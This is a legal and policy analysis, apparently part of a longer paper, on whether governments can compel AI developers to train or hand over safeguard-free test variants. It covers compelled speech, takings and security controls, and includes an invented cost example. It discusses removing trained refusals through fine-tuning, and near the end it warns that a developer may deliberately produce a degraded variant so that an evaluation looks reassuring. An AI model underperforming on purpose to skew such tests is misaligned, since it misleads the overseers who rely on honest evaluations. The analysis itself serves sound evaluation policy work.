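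A frontier model that can write working exploits is more comparable to a pesticide than to raisins. The pesticide comparison is strongest where the developer must submit test results or give supervised access. It is weaker if the government demands a permanent copy of the weights, which looks more like taking part of a raisin crop.

A market condition would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and it would come too late for one whose weights are already public. To cover unreleased models, a legislature would need a duty more like the Australian or British notices, which apply to a company because of what it does, not because it has asked for permission to sell.

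### Whether a safeguard-free model is too dangerous to compare

A developer could object that none of these test articles is as dangerous as an AI model without safeguards. A children's syrup is supposed to be safer than the adult tablet. A flask of solvent can poison the people near it, but a thief can copy a model's weights without limit and put them to any use.

The objection is right about the physical products. It is less convincing for radio test software and the capabilities that the UK demands, because thieves can copy those too. A method of reading Apple's encrypted backups could expose the private data of millions of people, but the British government still sought one, and Parliament had allowed for such demands. Legislatures are evidently willing to make companies create dangerous capabilities, whether or not that is wise.

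An AI variant is less worrying than a weakened Apple product in one respect, because a developer can train a separate helpful-only copy and leave the public model's refusals intact. Apple would have to weaken a product that people rely on, which would put its customers at risk even if nothing leaked. Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses would probably not apply to a separate copy, because the copy weakens nothing that other people use. But the copy could still be stolen or misused, and the victims could include people who have never used the model.

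The danger an order adds also depends on the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI already make safeguard-free variants for their own tests, so an order for supervised access would give some more people access and perhaps add some connections, but it would not create a new kind of model. For a developer that has never made such a variant, the order would create the danger. The safety objection is therefore strongest for these developers, and the legal basis for an order is also weakest for them.

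Legislatures have dealt with similar worries by writing limits into the law. Australia excluded capabilities to remove electronic protection from what companies can be ordered to build, and Congress lets the FDA waive required pediatric studies of drugs that would be unsafe for children. An AI statute could likewise authorise fine-tuning that removes refusals but forbid officials to order training on weapons data or to move the weights off the developer's systems. A developer's fear of leaks is a good reason for limits like these, but a much weaker reason to think that a legislature could not create the duty at all.

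## Whether an order to build a model is compelled speech

A law that expressly ordered developers to train safeguard-free variants would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which stops American governments from forcing people to express a message as well as from silencing them. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag, and later compelled-speech claims build on that decision.

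No court appears to have decided whether an order to train a model compels speech. A developer would have to show that the model is speech and that the order forces the developer to express something. If it succeeded on both points, the court would decide how strong a justification the government needs.

### Code, weights and answers

A developer's best First Amendment claim would be for the code its engineers write to train the variant, but it could also claim protection for the resulting weights or the variant's answers.

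The leading cases on code involve people who wanted to publish it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, needed a government licence to share Snuffle, his encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1996), a federal court in California held that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech. Matsnev's *Code Speak* describes how the court compared code to French and German, and to a player piano roll, which the First Amendment protects even though it only operates a machine. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion when it decided to rehear the case and never issued a replacement.

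Two other appeals courts reached similar conclusions but gave more weight to what code does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that a judge should consider the code's function when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit held that the information in the program was speech but its ability to unlock a disc was not, and upheld an order against posting the program online.

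Some decisions treat code almost entirely as a tool. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered software that generated buy and sell signals for currency traders. It found that the signals were not protected speech when the sellers told customers to follow them without using their own judgement. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), an engineer wanted to publish code for getting around the copy protection on video. The D.C. Circuit held that the law against this targeted what the code did rather than what it communicated, and that the law would probably survive his challenge.

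These cases give a developer some protection for new training code, but fine-tuning a model to stop refusing may not require much of it. Engineers may only have to change some settings and supply new examples. The examples could raise a more serious speech problem than the code, because they are ordinary text. If an order made staff write several hundred helpful answers to questions about pathogens, they could fairly say the government was making them write things they object to. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by supplying the examples itself or letting the developer choose another method.

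Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with each other, but nobody discusses a model's weights one by one. Mark and Scher therefore compare weights to object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs, and say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*.

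That overstates the withdrawn opinion, which left the status of object code open. The trial court in the DVD case treated both source and object code as ways of expressing ideas. The player piano is also an awkward example for Mark and Scher, since few people can read a piano roll. Their conclusion about weights still seems right, but for a different reason. Somebody composed the tune on a piano roll, whereas the training process sets a model's billions of weights automatically, and the developer often learns what the model will say only by running it.

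The variant's answers look most like speech, but they may not be the developer's speech. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment protects a model's output as the expression of the person using it, much as it protects what someone writes with any other tool. In a capability test, the user is a government evaluator, so on this view the test doesn't make any private person speak.

Courts have not settled whether AI output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review that ruling.

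### Apple's argument and the government's answer

In its dispute with the FBI over the San Bernardino iPhone, Apple made the best-known claim that an order to write software compels speech. In its first motion, quoted by iClarified, Apple said that its iOS 8 code "announced the value it placed on data security" by leaving out a back door. Apple argued that the government disagreed with that position and wanted new software expressing the opposite view.

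The US government (2016) answered that the legal system depends on people saying things they would rather not say, as witnesses do under subpoena. It noted that Apple had itself asked a court to make Samsung produce source code. It also questioned whether functional programming deserves full protection. It said Apple could put whatever it liked in the code's comments and variable names as long as the software worked, and that nobody outside Apple would see the code.

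The government relied most on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools had objected to a statute that withheld federal money from universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools had to send emails and post notices for the recruiters, but the Supreme Court held that this speech was incidental to a rule about conduct. It added that nobody would think a school agreed with everything its visitors said. The government argued that unlocking a phone was also conduct, and that the public would understand Apple was acting under a court order.

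Apple (2016) replied that writing a new operating system involves many expressive choices, including the programming language, data structures and algorithms. It cited *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that making someone say what they otherwise would not say necessarily changes the content of their speech. Apple would also have to sign the software cryptographically, which it regarded as endorsing code it considered dangerous. It argued that the government's theory would let the state make an artist paint a poster if the poster served a permissible end.

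The case ended before any judge chose between these arguments, and they apply unevenly to AI. The comparison with witnesses works well for an existing helpful-only model, because a developer that hands it over is giving evidence it already has. It works poorly for a new variant, because a witness must report what they know but does not have to make anything. The Media Institute (2016), a communications policy foundation that supported Apple, pointed out that testimony is an old practice with clear legal authority, whereas making a company write and sign software was new.

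Apple's argument about signing the software hardly applies to a test variant. The Media Institute quoted a commentator who said that Apple, by signing, "would be being forced to lie to the phone". A developer doesn't have to vouch for a test variant. It can label the files as made under protest, and the evaluator will know why the refusals are missing.

### Parades, wedding websites and news feeds

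Three Supreme Court decisions since *Barnette* support a developer's compelled-speech argument better than Apple's dispute does. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), a state court had ordered the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade to include a group whose message they did not want to convey. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a parade is expressive even if it has no single clear message, and that the organisers could choose what to leave out.

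A developer could argue that refusal training is also a choice about what to leave out. The comparison works for the public model, whose answers reach millions of people. It is much weaker for a separate test model, because the public model keeps its refusals. The parade organisers would have had little to object to if the state had asked them to hold a second, private march for an inspector.

In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), a designer wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples. The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make her create websites that conveyed a message she rejected. Özden's *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* applies this holding to AI training. However, Colorado had agreed before the ruling that the websites were expressive and that viewers would recognise them as the designer's work. A government ordering a test variant would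 not concede either point about the model.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but the majority said that a company expresses itself when it compiles and ranks other people's posts according to its own standards. *Does the First Amendment protect Anthropic from Hegseth?* suggests that Anthropic could make a similar argument about safeguards against mass surveillance or AI-controlled weapons.

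The majority in *Moody* did not consider feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined it, wrote separately that a company's use of AI might weaken the link between a decision to remove a post and any human being's constitutional rights. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), which concerned a California law on addictive feeds, the Ninth Circuit treated whether an algorithm expresses anything as dependent on the facts about each service. A developer in California will therefore probably have to prove what its refusal training expresses, with documents and testimony from the people who designed it.

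### A private audience and no attribution

A test variant normally goes to one evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. It carries no public message, and nobody takes its answers for the developer's opinions. The government made similar points about Apple's code, relying on two appeals court decisions. *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011) involved an investment firm that had to file information with its regulator, and *United States v. Sindel* (1995) involved a lawyer who had to report clients who paid in cash. Both courts were less concerned about compelled statements that the public would not see.

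Apple replied that speech does not need an audience, citing *Spence v. Washington* (1974). A student had hung an upside-down American flag with a peace symbol from his window, and the Supreme Court protected the display without evidence that any member of the public had seen it. But the student had chosen to communicate something and had put it where people could see it. A developer that makes a variant under protest, for use in a locked room, has not chosen to communicate anything, and the public cannot see the variant.

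A more recent Ninth Circuit decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which came before the case on addictive feeds, is a better answer to the government. California had required online businesses to write reports on how their products might harm children and give them to the state on request. The state argued that the reports would stay confidential. The court held that the First Amendment still applied, because the businesses had to write the reports and give their own opinions about risk. This ruling binds the federal trial courts in California, so a regulator there cannot rely on confidentiality alone.

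The lack of attribution is not decisive either. In *Moody*, the majority said the Court had never made a compiler's protection depend on whether people might mistake others' speech for the compiler's own. But that reasoning protected companies whose own public products would have changed. Privacy and the lack of attribution therefore matter mainly as evidence that an order is about measurement rather than expression. They help the government more if it demands a working model than if it demands the developer's written opinion of the model's dangers.

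### Whether trained values are editorial choices

During the Pentagon dispute, several organisations argued that the values a developer trains into a model are protected expression. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the Cato Institute and other groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic (FIRE, 2026). The groups wrote that people at Anthropic had "shaped [Claude's] expression" and that an order to remove constraints would change what Claude can "say, analyze, and refuse". They called this "classic compelled speech", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*.

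*The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), a law firm post, is more cautious. It distinguishes making a company sell its product from making it modify the product's safety architecture, and says that trained values "arguably constitute expressive choices".

Özden, then a law student at Cornell, gives the fullest version of the argument. Anthropic's researchers wrote a constitution for Claude, a document of about 30,000 words on how it should act and why. It is plainly speech. Anthropic then uses the constitution to train the model, and its staff must judge, for example, whether the model refuses too often or has become too preachy. Özden argues that this makes training expressive too, and that the weights are the finished work, as the website was in *303 Creative*.

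Özden reads the brief from FIRE and the other groups as protecting Claude's outputs. Özden argues that on their theory the government might still make Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights, because the outputs would no longer be Anthropic's speech if the government ran the model. Özden's theory would cover such an order because the compelled expression would occur during training, whoever used the model afterwards.

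There are several good replies to the claim that training is editorial:

- **Refusals may reflect engineering judgements.** Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", according to the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A company that says its product is too unreliable for a job is giving a safety warning. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so its motives were mixed.
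- **Developers adjust refusals to suit customers.** In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. That looks more like fitting a product to a customer than revising an editorial position, although a newspaper can also publish different editions.
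- **The argument could cover almost any product.** A carmaker also makes judgements about safety when it tunes its brakes. Mark and Scher compare software to a skyscraper, whose architecture can be expressive although its lift shafts and fire exits are functional. Refusing to help someone make a pathogen seems closer to the fire exit.

Özden anticipates the last objection by imagining a law against training civilian robots to kill people. Strict constitutional review of such a law would seem harsh. But without any protection for training, the government could make every model praise the president. This serious concern is a good reason not to hold that training is never expressive. A court could protect the political or moral opinions that a developer trains into a model without giving the same protection to a refusal to write exploits.

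Özden's argument also doesn't fully fit the Pentagon dispute. Özden assumes that Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's constitution, but the disputed restrictions were purely contractual.

Neither ruling on the Pentagon's designation decided whether an order to build a model is compelled speech. *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), from EFF, a digital rights group that joined FIRE's brief, notes that the California court found retaliation but left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech. The D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, but it was reviewing an exclusion from supplying the government, not an order to build anything.

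The California ruling also lets a developer argue retaliation, whether or not models are speech. A company can make this claim if officials order it to build a variant soon after it criticises them and don't order its competitors to do the same. It would need evidence of motive, which in Anthropic's case came from public statements by Hegseth and Trump.

### Building for testing and building for use

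A developer has less reason to object to an order to build a model for testing than to an order to build one for use. If the Pentagon had made Anthropic train a model for autonomous weapons, the model would have acted on values that Anthropic rejects, with real-world consequences. A test variant only shows an evaluator what the existing model could do without its refusals. The developer's public model still refuses, and the company can still explain why.

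A helpful-only model also does not express the opposite of the developer's values, because leaving out refusal training does not teach it that biological weapons are good. Özden's comparison with the wedding websites therefore fits a demand that Anthropic write a new constitution approving of mass surveillance better than it fits a demand for a model with no instructions on the subject.

A developer's compelled-speech claim may be weaker still if it already builds safeguard-free models. OpenAI and Anthropic make them for their own tests, so it would be hard for either company to argue that making another expresses a view it finds abhorrent. A developer that had always refused to make such models, and had publicly explained why, would be more persuasive.

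Even if refusal training is editorial, the government can sometimes examine editorial choices. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), a retired army officer sued over a television programme about him and wanted to question its producer about how he chose what to include. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not give the producer an absolute privilege to refuse. The case concerned evidence for a defamation claim, so it does not support a general power to inspect newsrooms. But it suggests that a developer could not withhold an existing helpful-only model just because it shows how the company edits the public one.

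The developer's best response is that *303 Creative* protects people from having to create an expressive work at all. If Özden is right that the expression happens during training, it makes no difference that only an evaluator will use the model. An artist who objects to painting a poster would still object if it were going to be kept in a vault. The purpose of the test matters more if the court regards training mainly as conduct, which seems the better view when the training removes refusals about weapons and hacking.

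On FIRE's theory, supervised access gives the developer a better speech claim, because the variant runs on the developer's own servers and the developer therefore produces the answers. Handing over a copy of the weights would weaken that claim but be far more dangerous. A regulator shouldn't give up the safer arrangement to avoid this argument, since a court would probably see the answers as responses to the government's own questions.

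### Which level of scrutiny applies

If the order burdens speech, the result depends largely on how strictly the court reviews it. The table applies each standard of review to an order to train a new variant. The results in the last column are judgements about what is likely, since no court has reviewed such an order.

| Standard | When it applies | What the government must show | Probable result |
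|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The order regulates conduct and does not burden speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim | The order survives |
| *Zauderer* | A company must disclose facts about what it sells | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, serves a proper aim and is not unduly burdensome | A poor fit for building a model, but a good fit for some reports of test results |
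| Intermediate scrutiny | The order targets function and burdens speech only incidentally | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and no more burden than that aim needs | Survives if the testers have a real need for the variant |
| Strict scrutiny | The order makes the developer express particular content | A compelling aim and narrow tailoring | Fails if a less intrusive test would work |

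The *Zauderer* rule comes from a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require a lawyer's advertisement to warn clients that they might owe costs if they lost. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply the rule to notices about state-funded abortions that California required in pregnancy clinics, because the notices did not concern the clinics' own services and the subject was controversial.

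A duty to publish a model's score on a hacking test could fit this rule, because the score is a fact about the developer's product. A duty to call the model "dangerous" would be harder to defend. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because it compelled the companies to give opinions on contested subjects. But in a preliminary ruling in *X.AI v. Bonta* in March 2026, a federal court refused to suspend a California requirement that AI developers publish a summary of their training data.

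None of these disclosure cases supports making a company train a model. In 2016, relatives of people killed in San Bernardino tried to bring Apple's code under the more lenient rules for commercial speech. They argued that the order to write software for the FBI lawfully compelled "commercial speech in the form of functional code" (Clayborn, Godoy and colleagues, 2016, *Amicus Curiae Brief*). The Media Institute answered that commercial speech means speech that proposes a transaction, which the FBI software would not do. A test variant that nobody can buy does not propose a transaction either.

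Intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely standard if a court finds that the order involves some speech. Courts applied it to code in *Junger* and *Corley*, and the Supreme Court applied it in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) to a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, and upheld it because the government's concern about China collecting users' data was unrelated to what people said on the app.

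A regulator could similarly say that it wants to know whether a model can design a pathogen, regardless of the developer's views on pathogens. The government would not have to prove that its order was the least restrictive option, but it would need evidence that the variant would reveal something useful. SecureBio's results on DNA screening, with and without trained refusals, are this sort of evidence. The order would be harder to defend if the developer already had a suitable helpful-only model, because making staff train another would burden them for little benefit.

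A developer would argue for strict scrutiny instead. Under *Riley*, compelled speech is content-based, since it makes people say something they otherwise would not. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), New Hampshire could not make a couple display the state motto on their license plate, partly because the state had other ways to identify cars. A developer could say that an order to train a model to answer questions about pathogens specifies content. Özden thinks that content-based rules on training should face strict scrutiny, while a neutral rule that a company can satisfy only by retraining would probably face intermediate scrutiny. The wording of the order could therefore affect the standard, because an order for access sufficient to measure a capability is more neutral than one that specifies what the model must output.

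Some orders could survive strict scrutiny. Preventing a biological attack is a compelling aim, and in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court applied a demanding standard but still upheld a ban on some kinds of speech that helped terrorist groups. The government would have more difficulty showing that an order was narrowly tailored, because it would have to rule out the same alternatives as under the All Writs Act, such as using the developer's own test records. It might succeed against a company with closed weights, no helpful-only model and a public product that refused every relevant question. An order to train a new variant would probably fail if the developer already had a usable one.

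A court may never have to choose a standard. Matsnev argues that judges should resolve cases like Apple's by holding that the All Writs Act does not authorise orders to write code, which would leave the constitutional question undecided. The Media Institute suggested the same in 2016. Judges often prefer a plausible reading of a statute that avoids a serious constitutional problem, so the speech argument could help a developer even if it would lose on the First Amendment itself. It is most likely to help under the All Writs Act or the Defense Production Act, where the power to compel new work is already doubtful. If Congress expressly required developers to train test variants, a court would have no narrower reading to adopt and would have to decide whether the requirement compels speech.

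## Weighing the burden and writing the order

An order can have statutory authority and survive a First Amendment challenge but still be too expensive or too dangerous. A developer can object to the expense, the risk of theft or misuse, having to make unwilling staff do the work, and the loss of its trade secrets. A regulator can address most of these objections in the wording of the order, and can often get the same test done without making the developer create anything.

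### Staff and computing costs

Developers have not published what it costs to make a safeguard-free variant, so an agency should ask for an itemised estimate before it sets the terms of the order. If a developer objects to the cost, the government can pay it, as the FBI had to pay New York Telephone.

A shortage of specialists is harder to fix. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may have nobody who has set up secure outside access before, or its experienced staff may be too busy. Comparing the work with the company's total headcount, as the Justice Department did with Apple, does not show whether the right specialists are available. Charnock and colleagues suggest following published standards to shorten negotiations and appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation.

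An agency can also let the developer choose the dates within a window of perhaps two months and keep selling the model in the meantime. A delayed release could cost the developer far more than the work itself, and reimbursement would not normally cover that loss. Small companies may need more direct help. The European Commission's Code of Practice lets them ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations, and an American agency could lend them engineers or pay for computing in advance.

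### Theft and misuse

Someone could steal a variant's weights or misuse an account that gives access to it. The missing refusals add limited danger if the thief is skilled, because that thief could steal the public model's weights and fine-tune the refusals away. They add more if the thief can run a model but not train one, and most if an evaluator or employee misuses an account, because that person may have no way to alter the model. Much of the added risk therefore comes from extra copies and extra people with access, and the order can limit both.

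Some variants add little danger. The Code exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is already free to download.

Evaluators can test on the developer's own systems, through an API or in a room at its offices, which avoids making a copy of the model for the government. Charnock and colleagues list controls that other industries use for outside auditors, including background checks, escorts, accounts that expire automatically and logs of what each visitor does. If the weights must leave the company, the Code's rules for unreleased models are a sensible minimum. They include a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption in storage and transit, and limits on who can physically reach the machines. The order should also name the agencies that may take part, because NIST allows evaluators from across government to join its centre's tests.

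During on-site testing, the government may ask classified questions about pathogens or military networks, and a developer that logs every question to detect misuse will see them. The Code forbids developers to store or analyse an outside evaluator's questions and answers without permission. As a compromise, the developer could log who connected and for how long, while a security-cleared official outside the test team reviews the content. Secure enclaves, computing environments that protect each side's data from the other, may eventually work better. For now, according to Charnock and colleagues, they require everyone to be online at once and need to become more efficient at large computations.

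These precautions do not remove the risk. If a developer has weak security and has never made a variant, a regulator may do better to accept a less informative test of the existing model with its filters off.

### Employees who refuse

Some engineers may object to removing a model's refusals even if their employer agrees. During the San Bernardino dispute, The New York Times reported that some Apple engineers might resign rather than write the software the FBI wanted.

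The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, but an order addressed to a company does not force any particular person to do the work. An employee can ask for other duties or resign. Someone who stays and deliberately obstructs a court order could be in contempt, so the order should let the company choose its own team or hire contractors. If too many people left for the company to comply, it could raise that as a defence, though a court would expect it to have tried.

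Apple also argued that conscripting the company violated its right to due process, which courts interpret as forbidding some arbitrary uses of power even when the procedure is fair. Courts apply that rule only to extreme conduct, and an order that compensates the developer and has clear legal authority would probably not qualify. The objection is still a good reason to let government staff do the fine-tuning where they can.

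### Trade secrets and takings

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use but requires it to pay just compensation. A takings objection therefore usually affects what the government must pay rather than whether it can have the model.

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that trade secret law is the main protection for model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and a mathematical training process produces the weights. The Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) established that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to register its pesticides. Whether the government had taken the data depended on what the law promised when the company handed them over:

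| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result if the agency used or disclosed them |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about secrecy for such data | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for trade secrets | Possibly a taking |
| After September 1978 | Only limited protection, set out in the statute | No taking |

Musser concludes that lawmakers can reduce the risk of takings claims by not promising secrecy. That advice suits laws meant to inform the public, but not an order for a safeguard-free variant, because nobody wants the government to publish one. The agency should promise confidentiality, keep the promise, and accept that it may have to pay if it fails.

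The strength of a developer's claim also depends on when it trained the model. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that courts ask what secrecy a company could reasonably expect when it developed the information. A developer therefore has a better claim for a model it trained before the testing law existed than for one it trained afterwards.

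xAI made a takings claim against the California law on training data summaries. In March 2026 the court found that the claim was unlikely to succeed "as pled", in words quoted by Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), because xAI had described its secrets too abstractly. The judge nevertheless saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). By June xAI had appealed, Musser reports. A developer that had to surrender weights could identify its secret much more precisely than xAI did.

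It could also rely on *Horne*, the raisin case (opinion on FindLaw), in which the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as when it takes land. The growers lost all control of the raisins they had to set aside, which in one year came to 47% of the crop. The Court found a taking even though the growers might have received a share of any profit from the government's sales.

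A government that keeps a copy of the weights does something similar, although the developer still has its own copy and can go on selling access. Four weeks of supervised access takes much less from the developer. The value of that access is also easier to estimate, for example from what vetted customers pay for a version with fewer filters, whereas developers of closed models do not normally sell their weights.

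A takings claim will rarely stop a federal order in advance. In *Monsanto* the Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have blocked the pesticide law, because the company could sue the government for compensation afterwards. The raisin growers, however, refused to comply and successfully used the Takings Clause as a defence against fines of more than $680,000. A developer fined for withholding its weights might try the same defence.

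A testing statute should therefore include a way to claim payment. Musser recommends arbitration, which the pesticide law used. He contrasts that law with a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. A federal appeals court struck down the Massachusetts law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* because it gave the companies no way to claim compensation.

### Notice and a hearing

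Due process also requires fair procedure. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs what the company stands to lose, how far an extra procedure would reduce the chance of a mistake, and how much it would burden the government. This test favors letting a developer object before it has to train a new variant. Hearing the objection first delays the government by a few days, while a developer that wins only afterwards has already done the work and taken the risk.

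An agency could allow ten working days for objections and suspend any new training until it has answered them. The duty to preserve existing versions should continue in the meantime. Fair procedure also requires clear wording, because a court should not punish a company for misreading an order that a competent engineer could read two ways.

### Getting the test without ordering creation

A government can get much the same test in four ways without ordering the developer to train a new model. Each still needs a legal basis or the developer's agreement.

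| Route | Who does the work | Who bears the main risk | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request an existing version | The developer opens access and the government tests | The developer, whose systems hold the model | The developer has no suitable version |
| Fine-tune through a restricted interface | The government trains, and the developer runs and secures the tool | The developer for theft, the government for a failed fine-tune | The developer has no tool that can accept harmful examples |
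| Fine-tune with the weights | The government | The government for security, though a leak would cost the developer its trade secret | The government lacks the staff or hardware |
| Make testing a condition of sale or procurement | The developer | The developer, which can avoid it by not selling | The model is for internal use only, or its weights are already public |

The public shares the risk of a leak in every case. An existing version is the best choice if there is one, because testing it creates no new model. A restricted interface is the next best, because the weights stay where they are and government staff do the work that the developer's engineers may object to. But if the developer has no such interface, ordering it to build one would require it to write new software, which raises the same argument as the San Bernardino case.

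Taking the weights of a closed model should be the last resort. It carries the greatest security risk and gives the developer its best takings claim, and the government may lack the staff to do the work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the American testing centre as "tiny" and without a permanent leader.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors under Executive Order 14409. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not rely on developers for money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They could plausibly fine-tune models as well, although this would be a larger job than the federation proposes.

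A condition of sale needs legislation, but an agency can write a testing requirement into its own contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has drafted terms that come close to such a requirement. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) forbids an AI system to refuse requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but explicitly does not require retraining the model or altering its weights. The government could run its own benchmarks, but only on the system as supplied to government users. A supplier might have to remove filters under these terms, but the refusals trained into the model would stay.

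GSA narrowed the terms in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision limits the government to commercially available features and protects suppliers from having to disclose weights. An agency that wanted a helpful-only model would have to add its own term. An explicit term would also be fairer than informally pressuring companies that want government contracts.

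### What the order should contain

An engineer should be able to carry out the order from its text alone, and a judge should be able to tell whether the developer complied. A sound order does the following:

1. It identifies the model by name, version and date, and states whether a close snapshot is acceptable.
2. It lists each safeguard that must be absent, such as trained refusals on biology or output filters, and each one that stays on, such as logging.
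3. It requires a sworn statement, within a few days, of which versions exist, how the developer trained them, who has used them, and what the developer has deleted and when. Someone with direct knowledge should sign it.
4. It sets a fallback in case no suitable version exists. The tester might first try the public model with its filters off, then fine-tune through a tool the developer already has, and otherwise rely on the developer's test records. The order should require new training only if the law clearly allows it.
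5. It fixes the place of testing, names the evaluators and forbids copying the weights.
6. It sets a test period and a date on which all accounts expire. Outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who think that three weeks or less usually leaves no time to design new tests. The Code's 20 business days is a reasonable starting point.
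7. It states who pays, at what rates and up to what limit, and who settles disputes about the bill.
8. It requires the developer to destroy any variant made only for the test and to certify this in writing, once the time for appeals has passed. The test records survive, and so do versions the developer keeps for its own work.
9. It explains how to object, and which duties continue in the meantime.

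### An invented example

The company, law and figures in this example are invented. Larkfield sells a model, Larkfield 4. A statute lets a safety agency demand supervised access to existing models and fine-tuning tools, and requires the agency to reimburse the cost at $8,000 per staff-week plus computing. The agency wants to know whether the model could help an inexperienced person make a dangerous virus.

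Suppose first that Larkfield's sworn statement lists a helpful-only model. Two engineers spend a week opening a secured account, a security specialist spends a week checking it, and a coordinator works half-time during the four weeks of testing. The work takes five staff-weeks in total, and the computing for the tests costs $40,000.

Now suppose Larkfield has no helpful-only model but has a fine-tuning tool that its researchers use. The agency first tries the public model with its filters off, but the model refuses 184 of 200 questions, so the agency turns to the fallback in its order. Four Larkfield engineers spend two weeks adapting the tool for outsiders, and three government engineers spend three weeks preparing examples, training the variant and checking it. Computing for the training costs another $150,000.

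| | Helpful-only model exists | No helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's work | 5 staff-weeks | 13 staff-weeks |
| Government work before testing | None | 9 staff-weeks |
| Computing | $40,000 | $190,000 |
| Preparation | 5 working days | 30 working days |
| Test period | 20 working days | 20 working days |
| Larkfield's reimbursement | $80,000 | $294,000 |

The government's first fine-tuned variant answers nearly every question, but it scores only 64% on a harmless biology exam, compared with 81% for the public model. This suggests that the training damaged the variant. The team then mixes ordinary biology questions into the training examples. The second variant answers 188 of the 200 questions and scores 79% on the exam, so the agency uses it.

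The second case costs nearly four times as much and takes twice as long. That is probably still reasonable for a large company and a risk this serious, if the agency has first checked whether Larkfield's own test records answer the question. If Larkfield had no fine-tuning tool, the agency could not order it to build one under this statute. It would have to rely on the records and the filters-off test, and admit that it had not measured the model's full ability.

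### How orders go wrong

Without the biology exam at Larkfield, the first variant's low score could have been mistaken for a reassuring result. The same check matters even more when the developer does the training, because a developer that makes a variant under protest has little reason to make it a good one. Another warning sign is a variant that scores below the developer's published results on the same test. Evaluators can also try to jailbreak the original model, and should distrust the variant if the original then does better. Damage to a variant mainly undermines reassuring results, because a weakened variant that can still design a pathogen shows that the danger is real.

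A vague order for a model "without safeguards" usually produces the wrong version, often one that still refuses. Frequent refusals, stock warnings and log entries from an older model are signs of this mistake. Evaluators should try a few dozen questions on the first day, before they use up the test period. The phrase can also be too broad. Safeguards include account restrictions, so a developer that took the order literally might switch off the controls that keep unauthorized people from using the variant.

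The most lasting problem is that developers may stop keeping variants. If a government can demand only versions that exist, a company can avoid the demand by deleting its helpful-only model after its own tests, or by training in refusals from the start so that there is never a separate version. The Code's phrase "if it exists" creates the same incentive. Developers still have reasons to make variants, because they need them for research and because customers and regulators expect credible safety tests, but they have less reason to keep them for long.

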